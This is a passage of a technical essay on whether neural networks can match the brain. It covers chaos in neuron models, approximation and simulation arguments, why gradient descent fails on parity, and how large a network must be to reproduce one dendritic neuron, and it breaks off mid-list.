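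Computer models do not settle whether the brain's activity is chaotic, because the result depends on how the model neuron produces a spike. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports that networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and reset at a threshold, fire irregularly but are stable against tiny disturbances. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) found chaos in networks whose model neurons include the unstable upswing of voltage at the start of a spike.

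### Would matching the statistics be enough?

It may be fairer to test whether a network does the same things as the brain with the same probabilities than whether it follows the brain's exact trajectory. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification of stray spikes causes random variations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a neuron's voltage, which carry no information. They think the cortex copes with this noise mainly by using firing rates instead of exact spike timing. If their calculation is right, a brain put back into the same situation would not repeat its own trajectory, so we can hardly require a network to reproduce it.

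Researchers who model chaotic systems already use a similar test. *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) compares the regions of state space that the model and the real system visit, and how strongly each oscillates at different frequencies. It gives little weight to prediction error, which grows quickly even for a good model. By this standard, one of Trischler and D'Eleuterio's networks, with 60 hidden units, did well at imitating the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of air circulation. The network's timing was soon wrong, but it behaved like the Lorenz system started from a different state.

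However, a network can learn a system's rule almost correctly and still get its long-run statistics wrong. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on the Lorenz system until the average error in the rule was below 5%. The long-run averages from one such network were wrong by about 15 units, in a system whose variables range over a few tens of units. When they also trained the network to match the slopes of the rule, which determine how small disturbances grow or shrink, the error in the averages fell to about 0.65.

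Their explanation uses a property called shadowing. In certain chaotic systems, if the network matches both the rule and its slopes closely enough, every true trajectory has a network trajectory that starts from a slightly different state and stays near it forever. The network diverges from the particular trajectory it was meant to follow, but it still behaves in a way the real system could. The proof covers an idealised class of systems that may not include the brain. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) also reports that the long-run statistics of ordinarily trained models became less accurate as noise in the data increased, although two specialised training methods reduced the problem.

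It also matters which statistics the network matches. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied how abruptly the spikes of their model neurons begin. In some networks this turned chaos into stability, while the neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes hardly changed. Two circuits can therefore look the same in recordings and respond quite differently to a disturbance. Similarly, a network could use every word as often as a certain person does and still give answers that have nothing to do with the questions. It needs to match the probability of each response given what has happened so far. If it did this for every history that could arise, it would do what the brain does in the sense of giving the same outputs with the same probabilities, even though nobody could use it to predict what a particular person will say next week.

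### Spikes and thresholds

The error bound assumes that the rule has a finite sensitivity $K$. A model neuron with a sharp threshold has no finite $K$, because two voltages on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, yet only one leads to a spike. As Hutter points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, the output of a network with continuous activation functions cannot jump. Such a network can therefore make the average error small, but not the largest error.

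A small average error is less reassuring in a system that runs in time. Suppose a steep sigmoid replaces the threshold and is wrong in only one millionth of the voltage range, and that voltages are spread evenly over the range. A circuit of 1,000 neurons that updates 1,000 times a second then makes about one mistake every second. Each mistake can add or remove a spike and so affect everything that follows. The effect soon fades if the circuit damps such disturbances, but in a chaotic circuit the approximation stops following the original trajectory, though it may keep the same statistics.

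The sharp threshold is a simplification. A real spike is a fast but continuous electrical process, and physiologists describe it with differential equations, to which Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem can apply. However, these equations are highly sensitive near the threshold. In Engelken and colleagues' model, a neuron whose spikes begin fairly abruptly can have a sensitivity of 1,000 per second at the threshold. With that value for $K$, the bound grows as much in ten milliseconds as it does in a second in the table above. Real errors grow more slowly, because a neuron spends little time near its threshold. A network built from threshold units avoids this difficulty because its own units can jump.

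### The simulation argument

Another argument for the existence of a brain-like network relies on computation instead of approximation:

1. A computer could simulate a brain accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour.
2. The simulation would take polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
3. As noted earlier, a calculation with 0s and 1s that takes $T$ steps fits into a network whose size grows no faster than $T^2$.
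4. Therefore some network of polynomial size does what the brain does.

The $T^2$ result is a theorem, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) cites it as established. Roughly, a program that runs for $T$ steps can use at most $T$ cells of memory, so a network can hold a copy of all the cells for each step, with a few units that compute each copy from the previous one. The claims that a computer could simulate a brain, and that it could do so in polynomial time, are assumptions. Researchers have run simplified simulations of a fly's brain, but nobody has simulated a human brain well enough to reproduce a person's behaviour.

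A polynomial number of units can still be very large. If simulating one second took 10¹⁸ steps, the formula would allow 10³⁶ units. But there are ways to build the network with fewer units. Kratsios and colleagues show that networks can carry out standard methods for solving differential equations with about as much computation as the methods themselves require. A recurrent network needs only enough units to compute one update, because it can reuse them at every step.

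Running a recurrent network for longer can take the place of making it larger. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1991 that a finite recurrent network can simulate a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, although this requires units that store numbers with unlimited digits. Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei proved in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) that for every continuous function of one input between −1 and 1, there is a single recurrent network with fixed weights that approximates it as accurately as desired if it runs for long enough. Under the ordinary theorem, each improvement in accuracy would require a new network.

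### Penrose and non-computable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption that a computer could simulate a brain. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A mathematician who trusts the rules can see that this statement is true. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding cannot consist of following rules, as a computer does, and that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He expected a future theory of quantum mechanics and gravity to describe this process. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

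The usual reply to the argument from Gödel is that it requires the mathematician to know that the rules are consistent. A computer can also prove that *if* the rules are consistent, the statement is true. To do better than the computer, people would have to know that the rules behind their own reasoning are consistent, but nobody can write those rules down, and mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. The argument then depends on an idealised reasoner, and a real brain is probably not one.

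The physics is also speculative. Only new physics could make the brain impossible to simulate, because a conventional computer can calculate the behaviour of a system that obeys ordinary quantum mechanics. The calculation might be extremely slow, so quantum effects could still undermine the claim about polynomial time. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the necessary quantum states in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work on a scale of milliseconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still shorter than a spike. No experiment has found a non-computable process in a brain.

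Even if Penrose were right, a suitable network might exist, because the universal approximation theorem does not require the target to be computable. If the brain's rule of change met the conditions of Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem, some network would approximate the brain's behaviour over any finite time to any chosen accuracy, but there might be no general method for finding its weights.

### Exact quantities and the body

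Voltages and concentrations vary continuously, but noise makes it implausible that a brain uses infinitely many decimal places, which no digital computer could store. If a neuron's voltage varies over about 20 millivolts below its threshold, and 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of that is noise, then at any moment the voltage has fewer than ten distinguishable levels, which four binary digits can record. In a chaotic brain, the later decimal places would still affect what happens next, but their effect would be effectively random. A simulation with a source of random numbers could produce the same range of behaviour with the same probabilities.

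Others object that a brain does nothing recognisable on its own, since its activity depends on hormones, muscles, the senses and other people. This is a good reason not to treat an isolated model of a brain as a complete account of a person, but it does not rule out a network taking the brain's place. The extended theorem allows for inputs, and a network could in principle receive the same signals from the same body. Connecting the network to a body does make the task harder, because a wrong movement changes what the eyes see next. The network's errors therefore lead to unfamiliar inputs, possibly from outside the region where the approximation is good.

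Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human intelligence has any stable function to approximate, and the answer is similar. A person's responses change with age and experience, but they can still follow a fixed rule if the state includes whatever changes. A fixed list of neurons would be an awkward way to describe the growth and death of cells. A molecular description could handle them, because the laws of chemistry stay the same as the cells change, but its state would be vastly larger.

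## Which functions can a network represent but not learn by gradient descent?

Even if some network can compute what a brain computes, training still has to find its weights. Gradient descent has almost no chance of finding them for some functions that a small network can compute exactly. The standard example is parity, the function that outputs whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1.

### A small network for parity

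The parity of three input bits is 1 if one or three of them are on, and 0 if none or two are. Three threshold units that each add up the bits are enough to compute it. The first outputs 1 if at least one bit is on, the second if at least two are, and the third if all three are. The output neuron computes the first unit's output minus the second's plus the third's.

| Bits on | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | First − second + third |
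|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same design works for any number of bits, with one unit per bit and alternating signs. Setting a bit's weights to zero leaves it out of the count. A network with 30 hidden units can therefore represent the parity of any subset of 30 bits. There are 2³⁰ such subsets, or about 1.07 billion, because each bit is either included or left out.

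Suppose someone secretly chooses which bits count, and a learner sees random strings of bits with the right answers. Each example gives an equation. If the answer for 101 is 1, for example, exactly one of the first and third bits counts. Each example rules out about half of the remaining possible choices, so 40 random examples almost always leave just one of the 1.07 billion. A computer can solve the equations to find it in a fraction of a second.

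Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on this problem. They gave it ten units per input bit, although one and a half per bit are enough to represent any parity. As the number of bits grew, the network learned less in a given number of steps. At about 30 bits, its accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained it.

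### Why the gradient carries so little information

The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Pick a bit that counts in one parity but not in the other. Flipping that bit changes the first parity's answer but not the second's, so if we pair up the inputs that differ only in that bit, the two parities agree on exactly one input in each pair. If we write the answers as +1 and −1, the average product of the two functions is zero, so they are uncorrelated.

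Let $h(x)$ be the target parity, $\hat y(x)$ the network's output, and $s(x)$ the slope of that output with respect to one of the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat y(x)\,s(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,s(x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. We can now work out how much this slope reveals about the target.

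1. The first term is the same whichever parity is the target, so all the information is in the second term, the correlation between $s$ and $h$.
2. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the correlations between $s$ and all $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits add up to no more than the average of $s^2$.
3. The average squared correlation with a single parity is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[s^2]/2^d$.

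Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved more generally that if the candidate targets are uncorrelated, the variance of the gradient across them is at most $G^2$ divided by the number of candidates. Here $G$ measures the typical size of the slopes of the network's output.

With 30 bits, the variance is at most $G^2$ divided by 1.07 billion, so the gradients for two targets typically differ by around $G/32{,}768$. Training usually estimates the gradient from a sample of examples, and the error of that estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Each step would need about a billion examples to make the error as small as the difference between the gradients, or about 10³⁰ examples with 100 bits.

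The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a wider or deeper network does not help. Training fails because the gradient points in nearly the same direction whichever parity is the target. Gradient descent therefore follows nearly the same path for every target and ends at a network that has little to do with the right answer. Local minima, the dips in the loss where gradient descent can get stuck, do not explain the failure.

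All this assumes that the target is unknown. Someone who knows which bits count can set the weights by hand. But training from random weights would be just as hard if the target used the same 15 of the 30 bits every time, because the initial weights are equally likely to favor any bit, so every set of 15 is equally hard to find.

If all the bits count, there is only one candidate, so the bound is uninformative, but training can still fail. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, coloured each square of a 13 by 13 grid black with probability one half and labelled each picture by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers learned to label its 1,000 training pictures correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, even though 1,000 examples are far more than algebra needs to solve for the 169 unknowns, one for each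 square.

A network can also fail to fit even its training examples. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) observed this when they trained on parity using small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They concluded that the obstacle was optimisation, whereas according to several theories it was a limit on what transformers can represent.

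### Statistical queries

In the 1990s Michael Kearns described statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over all the data instead of from individual examples. The algorithm chooses which averages to use, such as how often the first bit and the answer are both 1. Each average it receives can be off by up to a stated tolerance, and the algorithm must work even when the errors are the worst possible within that limit. Kearns proved that no statistical query algorithm can learn parities in polynomial time.

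The proof relies on the same lack of correlation. If the tolerance is 0.001, answering zero to a question about a correlation is accurate enough for all but about a million of the parities. Each question therefore rules out at most a million of the about 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits.

Full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the data before each step, fits this description as long as the gradient is slightly inexact. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work extended the bounds to training on small batches of examples, but only under limits on batch size and gradient precision. The bounds do not cover solving equations, because that method uses each example separately.

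Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch. Its updates are noisy because one example gives only a rough estimate of the average gradient, but this noise differs from the unhelpful error that Kearns's theory allows. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, describe the formal link between SGD and statistical queries as tenuous and list several problems on which the query bounds are too pessimistic. A proof that statistical queries cannot learn a function is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that SGD will struggle with it.

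### A starting network that makes SGD universal

Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that the difference between the two kinds of training can be large. If some algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no functions of bits from examples in polynomial time, then some network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights, can learn the same class almost as accurately when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target. The result still holds if a small amount of noise disturbs the weights at each step.

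The network imitates the other algorithm by using some of its weights as memory. Each training step writes to these weights, so the network can store information about individual examples and compute with it later. For parity, it can imitate a method that solves the equations.

Full-batch gradient descent cannot do this, because averaging mixes the examples together. Abbe and Sandon proved that for a large number of bits $n$, it fails on parities from any starting weights if it takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and the updates contain even a tiny amount of noise. With 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The noise can be so small that adding it to the answers instead would make no difference. It matters in the gradients because the contributions of different examples almost cancel out, and the noise hides what is left.

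Like the universal approximation theorem, the positive half of this result guarantees only existence, in this case of a good starting network. Building that network requires a learning algorithm that already works, and Abbe and Sandon concede that in practice there may be no obvious reason to train the network instead of running the algorithm. Engineers usually start from random weights, and for that case they conjecture that both SGD and full-batch training fail if the target is almost uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute.

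The result implies that if a brain learns by a polynomial-time procedure that works from examples, then some network trained by SGD could learn the same functions. Anyone who claims that such networks could never learn what brains learn must either deny that the brain's procedure takes polynomial time or add an assumption about the networks, for example that they start from random weights. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn what a brain does, and it does not help anyone find the right starting weights without already knowing how the brain learns.

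Finding the weights that best fit a data set is NP-hard. A method that always found them in polynomial time could also be used to solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient algorithm, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This result concerns the hardest data sets, so it does not show that any particular task is hard. Training also does not need the best possible fit, and engineers often use networks so large that many settings of the weights fit well.

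### Flat landscapes

Two results from 2026 give more detail about where ordinary training gets stuck. Both concern the loss landscape, in which each position is a setting of the weights and its height is the loss.

Barzilai and Shamir studied plain SGD, without the added noise or other changes that earlier proofs needed. One of their examples is a continuous version of parity. Parity alternates between 0 and 1 as more bits are turned on, and their target similarly oscillates along one direction in the input space. The network has to find this direction to learn the target. They proved that for standard two-layer networks, the number of examples SGD needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of inputs.

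In their proof, learning fails because the loss landscape is too flat. The average slope is so small that noise from individual examples swamps it, and the weights change almost at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. With 10,000 inputs, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01, so the network's output barely depends on the direction that matters. This does not contradict Abbe and Sandon's result, because the proof applies only when rare, extreme values do not dominate the gradients, and it does not cover every specially designed network.

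Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, in which units multiply their inputs together and pass the results up the branches of a tree. These networks can represent every parity, so gradient descent cannot learn everything they can represent. Yet when the network can represent the target, its loss landscape has no bad valleys, meaning that from any point that is not optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss rising along the way. The team also proved that a local minimum is global if no weights with a smaller overall size produce the same function. They checked the proofs of their main theorems by computer.

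Training can slow down near a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but falls away in some directions. For parity on $n$ bits, there is a saddle point around the half-learned solution, and moving a small distance $d$ from it reduces the loss by at most roughly $d^{n/2}$. With 30 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 reduces the loss by at most about 10⁻¹⁵, so the gradient barely indicates which directions lower it. Tree tensor networks are simpler than the networks engineers use, some of which do have bad local minima, so this is an example of how hardness can arise, not a general explanation.

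Parities that involve only a few bits are much easier to learn. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, and Abbe and Sandon showed that full-batch gradient descent can learn parities of $k$ bits efficiently if $k$ stays fixed while the total number of bits grows. Even so, learning such a function can take a much larger network than computing it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the two sizes for networks that learn from inexact gradients. Representing a known parity of $k$ bits out of $D$ takes a number of units proportional to $k$, however large $D$ is. To learn an unknown one from coarse gradients, the network must start with around $D^{k-1}$ units that respond in different ways. For three bits out of 100, this is about 10,000 units, ignoring constant factors, for a function that a handful can compute.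 More precise gradients reduce this number but require more examples.

Learning to do what a brain does may therefore take a much larger network than the smallest one that can do it.

### How the teaching signal can decide what a network learns

In the examples so far, training provided only the final answer. Gradient descent can learn some functions it otherwise could not if training also provides answers to parts of the problem.

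Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small pictures, each showing a straight line that slopes up or down. The network received several pictures at once and had to determine whether an odd number of the lines sloped downwards. When trained only on this final answer, the network learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers added a loss for classifying each line's slope, the same design learned the task within 2,500 steps for every number of pictures they tried. Networks easily learn to recognise slopes or to compute the parity of three bits when each task is trained separately. The final answer alone provides hardly any signal for learning both at once, because it is almost uncorrelated with any single picture until the network can already recognise the slopes in the others.

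He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for transformers in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained four-layer models from scratch to find the parity of strings of 8 to 256 bits, using one of three methods. In the first, the model was trained only on the final answer. In the second, it had to give the running parity at every position, meaning the parity of all the bits so far (1, 1, 0 and 1 for the string 1011). In both cases the model processed the whole string in a single pass. In the third, the model learned to write out the running parities one after another before it answered, and it could read what it had already written.

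| What training supplied | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | 0.66 for 8 bits, 0.50 for longer strings |
| The running parity at every position | At least 0.997 in 15 of 18 runs, 0.50 in the other three |
| Running parities that the model writes out as steps | 1.00 at every length |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The first two rows best show the difference between representing and learning. The models have the same architecture and answer the same question in one pass, so the success of 15 runs in the second row shows that the models in the first row failed because of their training, not because they were too small or too shallow. He and colleagues attach little weight to the runs with final answers only, which they report for completeness because their theorems concern something else, but the comparison still isolates the effect of training well.

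Training with intermediate targets probably succeeds because the first few targets are easy. The running parity at the second position depends on only two bits, so its gradient carries a strong signal, and what the model learns there can help with later positions. Writing the steps out simplifies the task further. Each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the model never has to learn a function of more than two bits. The model also comes to rely on the written steps, and accuracy fell back to about 0.50 when the researchers replaced them with meaningless filler.

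In a related test, longer training did not make up for missing intermediate targets. He and colleagues gave transformers a series of rearrangements of five objects and asked whether the combined rearrangement amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which is a parity problem. When the final answer was the only target, the models did no better than chance on series of 16 to 64 rearrangements, even after 120,000 training steps. When the targets included the result after each rearrangement, most of the models learned to tell odd from even.

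Theory also suggests that writing out steps helps a network handle new inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper limit on the errors that a transformer makes on strings it has not seen. For parity, the limit grows linearly with the string's length if the model writes out its steps, and exponentially if it does not. Their proof assumes an idealised learner that fits the training data with small weights and ends in a flat part of the loss landscape. Without written steps, the limit becomes too large to be useful for long strings, but the actual errors may still be small.

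Intermediate targets are not always enough. Three of the 18 runs learned nothing from them. On another task, He and colleagues' models narrowed 60 possible answers down to four and then guessed, for an accuracy of 25%, even though they had received targets at every position. The team attributes this to training, because researchers have known since the 1980s that a circuit with few layers can solve the task completely. The circuit's existence does not quite prove their point, since a transformer with four layers may be unable to represent it.

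Whether a network can learn a function therefore depends on the training signal as well as on the function and the network. Gradient descent can learn parity when it is trained on the running parities, but not when it is given only the final answer. An argument that brains can learn functions that networks cannot needs to consider the brain's teaching signals, which may be quite different from a single right answer at the end.

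### Too few examples

Parity is hard for gradient descent even though the examples contain all the information needed to learn it. In other cases the examples lack the information needed, so no training method can succeed.

For some families of functions, such as polynomials, accuracy improves as fast with the number of examples as with the number of adjustable coefficients. This does not hold for neural networks. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) studied all functions that ReLU networks with $n$ non-zero weights can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$ for every $n$. A large $\alpha$ means that even small networks can be very accurate. They asked how quickly a learning method that must work for all these functions can reduce its error as the number of examples $N$ grows.

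The answer hardly depends on $\alpha$. If we measure the typical error as a root mean square and there are $d$ inputs, no method can guarantee that the error falls faster than about

$$N^{-\left(\frac12+\frac1d\right)}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 2 and there are 100 inputs. A network with 100 non-zero weights can then come within 1/10,000 of the target. But if we ignore constant factors, we need about 70 million examples to guarantee a typical error that small. To guarantee it at every single input, we need something like 10⁴⁰⁰ examples, because the exponent is then only about $1/d$, or 1/100. This difference between the accuracy of the best network and the accuracy that examples can guarantee is called the theory-to-practice gap.

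The gap arises because a small network can produce a function that is zero almost everywhere but has a narrow spike in one place. If no example falls on the spike, the data are the same as they would be without it, so a better training algorithm or a faster computer cannot recover the spike. Grohs and colleagues assume that the examples contain no errors, and noise would only make learning harder. Their bound also applies to methods that don't use neural networks, and presumably to brains if they know nothing about the function except its values at the examples.

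Like the bound for parity, this result applies to the worst case. A learner can do much better if there is reason to assume the function has no hidden spikes.

### Why natural tasks are often easier

Networks do learn to recognise objects, transcribe speech and write computer programs, so these tasks must differ from the worst cases. Furman and colleagues point out that no correct explanation of this success can apply to every possible target, because parity is a possible target. The explanation must depend on something special about the functions that people want networks to learn.

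In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon suggest that correlation makes some functions learnable by gradient descent. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to respond at least slightly to the colour of that pixel. A small change of weights can strengthen the response and lower the loss, and later changes can improve on it. A parity of many bits allows no such partial success, because a network that takes account of 14 of the 15 relevant bits and ignores the last is right exactly half the time.

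Images and sounds also have local structure. Edges combine into shapes and shapes into objects, and each feature is useful before the network has learned the rest. Changing one pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows, whereas changing any relevant bit reverses the parity. Abbe and Sandon state this as a belief about natural data, not a theorem, and they show that correlation alone does not guarantee successful learning. For instance, if the target is a constant function with a small probability and a completely random function otherwise, the possible targets are correlated on average, but no efficient method can learn most of them.

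Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which tasks a network will learn through training. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of real ones, and no theory accounted for all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right more often than predictions that it would be easy. Predictions that a task is easy tend to rest on a network that someone has built by hand, which training may not find.

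Much of what brains do well, such as recognising faces or following speech, has the local and correlated structure that gradient descent can exploit. A person shown 30-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the same 15 unknown bits, would probably not find the rule either, at least without doing some algebra on paper. The failure of gradient descent on parity is therefore only weak evidence that it could not learn what a brain learns.

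## How large an artificial network does it take to reproduce one real neuron?

The size of a network that could match a brain depends on how much computation the brain does, which is easier to start measuring in a single neuron. If a real neuron only added up weighted inputs and applied one nonlinear function, as a point neuron does, a single artificial unit could replace it. Researchers have tested this by training networks to predict when a detailed computer simulation of a neuron will fire. For the same simulated cell, their estimates of the required network size range from about 5,000 to about 10 million adjustable numbers.

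### Why a dendrite is more than a wire

Stingl and colleagues explain that real dendrites contain channels that open or close depending on the voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours. If dendrites passed signals on passively, the effects of different synapses would roughly add up.

The most important of these channels here is the NMDA receptor, which sits at many excitatory synapses. It passes current only if glutamate, the chemical that the synapse releases, has bound to it and the local voltage is already raised. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel. Simulations often describe the unblocked fraction by

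$$B(V)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma V)/3.57}$$

where $V$ is the voltage in millivolts, $\gamma$ sets how steeply the block lifts, and the magnesium concentration has a standard value. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a $\gamma$ of 0.077 for human neurons. The unblocked fraction is then about 1% at −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. Current through the receptors raises the voltage, which unblocks more receptors, which let in more current. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, this feedback sets off a local electrical event called an NMDA spike.

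*Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reports that an NMDA spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along a branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. Dendrites also produce sodium spikes, which last a few milliseconds and often stay local, and calcium spikes, which can spread to the cell body and set off a burst of ordinary spikes.

The position of an input therefore matters. Two inputs on different branches roughly add up, while two on the same branch can have a larger effect than their sum. Order matters too, as Stingl and colleagues describe branches that respond most strongly when neighbouring synapses become active in quick succession from the tip towards the cell body. Many physiologists treat each branch as a semi-independent unit, but Hu and colleagues note that the right scale is still disputed, with proposals ranging from whole regions of the dendritic tree to single spines,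 the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit.

### From two layers to exclusive-or

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel proposed that a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type of cell in the cortex and hippocampus, works like a network with two layers. Each thin branch adds up its inputs and applies its own nonlinear function, and the cell body does the same with the branches' outputs:

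$$y=g\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, s(n_j)\Big)$$

Here $n_j$ is the total input to branch $j$, $s$ is the branch's nonlinear function, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the branch affects the cell body, and $g$ turns the final total into a firing rate. They found that this formula predicted the firing rates of a detailed simulation of a hippocampal neuron well.

The extra layer lets a neuron respond in ways that no point neuron with a threshold can, whatever its weights. Suppose synapses 1 to 4 are on one branch and 5 to 8 on another, and the neuron fires if at least three synapses on the same branch are active. It then fires for the groups 1234 and 5678, but not for 1256 or 3478. For a point neuron to do the same, the total weights of the first two groups would both have to be above the threshold and those of the last two both below it. This is impossible because each pair of totals adds up to the sum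 of all eight weights.

Human neurons may also compute exclusive-or, the parity of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is on. No point neuron with a steadily rising activation function can compute it. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that dendrites in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex produce calcium spikes that get smaller as the input gets stronger. Li and colleagues point out that the recordings established this response, but the evidence that it could support exclusive-or came from a computer model.

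In Li and colleagues' version of the model, a calcium spike has its full strength if it starts at the threshold of −36 millivolts. Its strength drops to 43% if it starts 10 millivolts higher and to 18% if it starts 20 millivolts higher. One group of synapses can bring the dendrite just to the threshold and trigger a large spike, but two groups together hold the voltage so high that only small spikes follow. When Li and colleagues activated the synapses at random times, the simulated neuron responded to either group alone but not to both together in at least 18 of 20 runs under each condition they repeated. It failed to do this when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant, because the voltage fell back too quickly. Nobody has confirmed the full effect in a living neuron.

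Computing exclusive-or also takes only two hidden threshold units, or a single unit whose activation function rises and then falls. The result is evidence against the standard point neuron model, but it does not suggest that replacing a real neuron takes a large network.

### The deep network of 2021

In a 2021 study, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to imitate everything a neuron does with its inputs. The study forms the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). Their target was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which divides the cell into many small electrical compartments and solves thousands of differential equations. They activated the synapses at random, at rates that varied over time, and generated more than 200 hours of simulated activity.

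They then trained artificial networks on these data. The input was a table showing which synapses were active in each recent millisecond, and the network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would fire in the current millisecond. They mostly used temporal convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights to a sliding window of the recent past.

They scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The team counted a network as a good approximation if its AUC reached 0.991. Because spikes are rare, an AUC of 0.991 is less precise than it sounds. If a neuron fires once a second, there are 999 silent milliseconds for every spike, and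 on average about nine of them will score higher than the spike.

As a check, the team first imitated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no dendrites. One hidden unit was enough, so the method does not automatically produce large networks. The layer 5 neuron was much harder to imitate. The first network to pass had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. The team trained 75 networks of different sizes, and those that passed had five to eight layers.

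They then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and increased the rate of the remaining excitatory inputs so that the neuron fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was then enough, using only the previous 43 milliseconds of input. The simulated dendrites still had their calcium channels, so most of the need for depth came from the NMDA receptors. The need for depth also depended on the shape of the cell, since restricting the synapses to part of the dendritic tree made the neuron easier to imitate. For a single branch with nine synapses, four hidden units were enough.

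Seven layers of 128 units make 896 units. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC), gives the figure as 600 to 900 point neurons. The network's units have a memory that ordinary point neurons lack, because each layer receives a stretch of past activity as well as present activity.

The claim that the neuron "needs" five to eight layers describes which networks of practical width succeeded after training. As noted earlier, one hidden layer can represent any yes-or-no function of 0s and 1s if it is wide enough. That includes functions of this cell's input, a table of 195,534 entries covering 1,278 input channels over 153 milliseconds. The team called their result an upper bound because training might have missed a smaller network. But they suspected that the bound was fairly tight, because the method had found the one-unit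 solution for the simpler neuron.

### The same neuron with 5,000 parameters

The bound turned out to be loose. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated cell, on the same data and to the same standard, with a recurrent design that is closer to how a neuron works. Once per millisecond, their model does the following:

1. It updates a fading trace of the recent activity at each synapse.
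2. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the contents of a set of memory units and proposes a change to each memory.
3. Each memory unit keeps part of its old value and adds part of the proposed change. A unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

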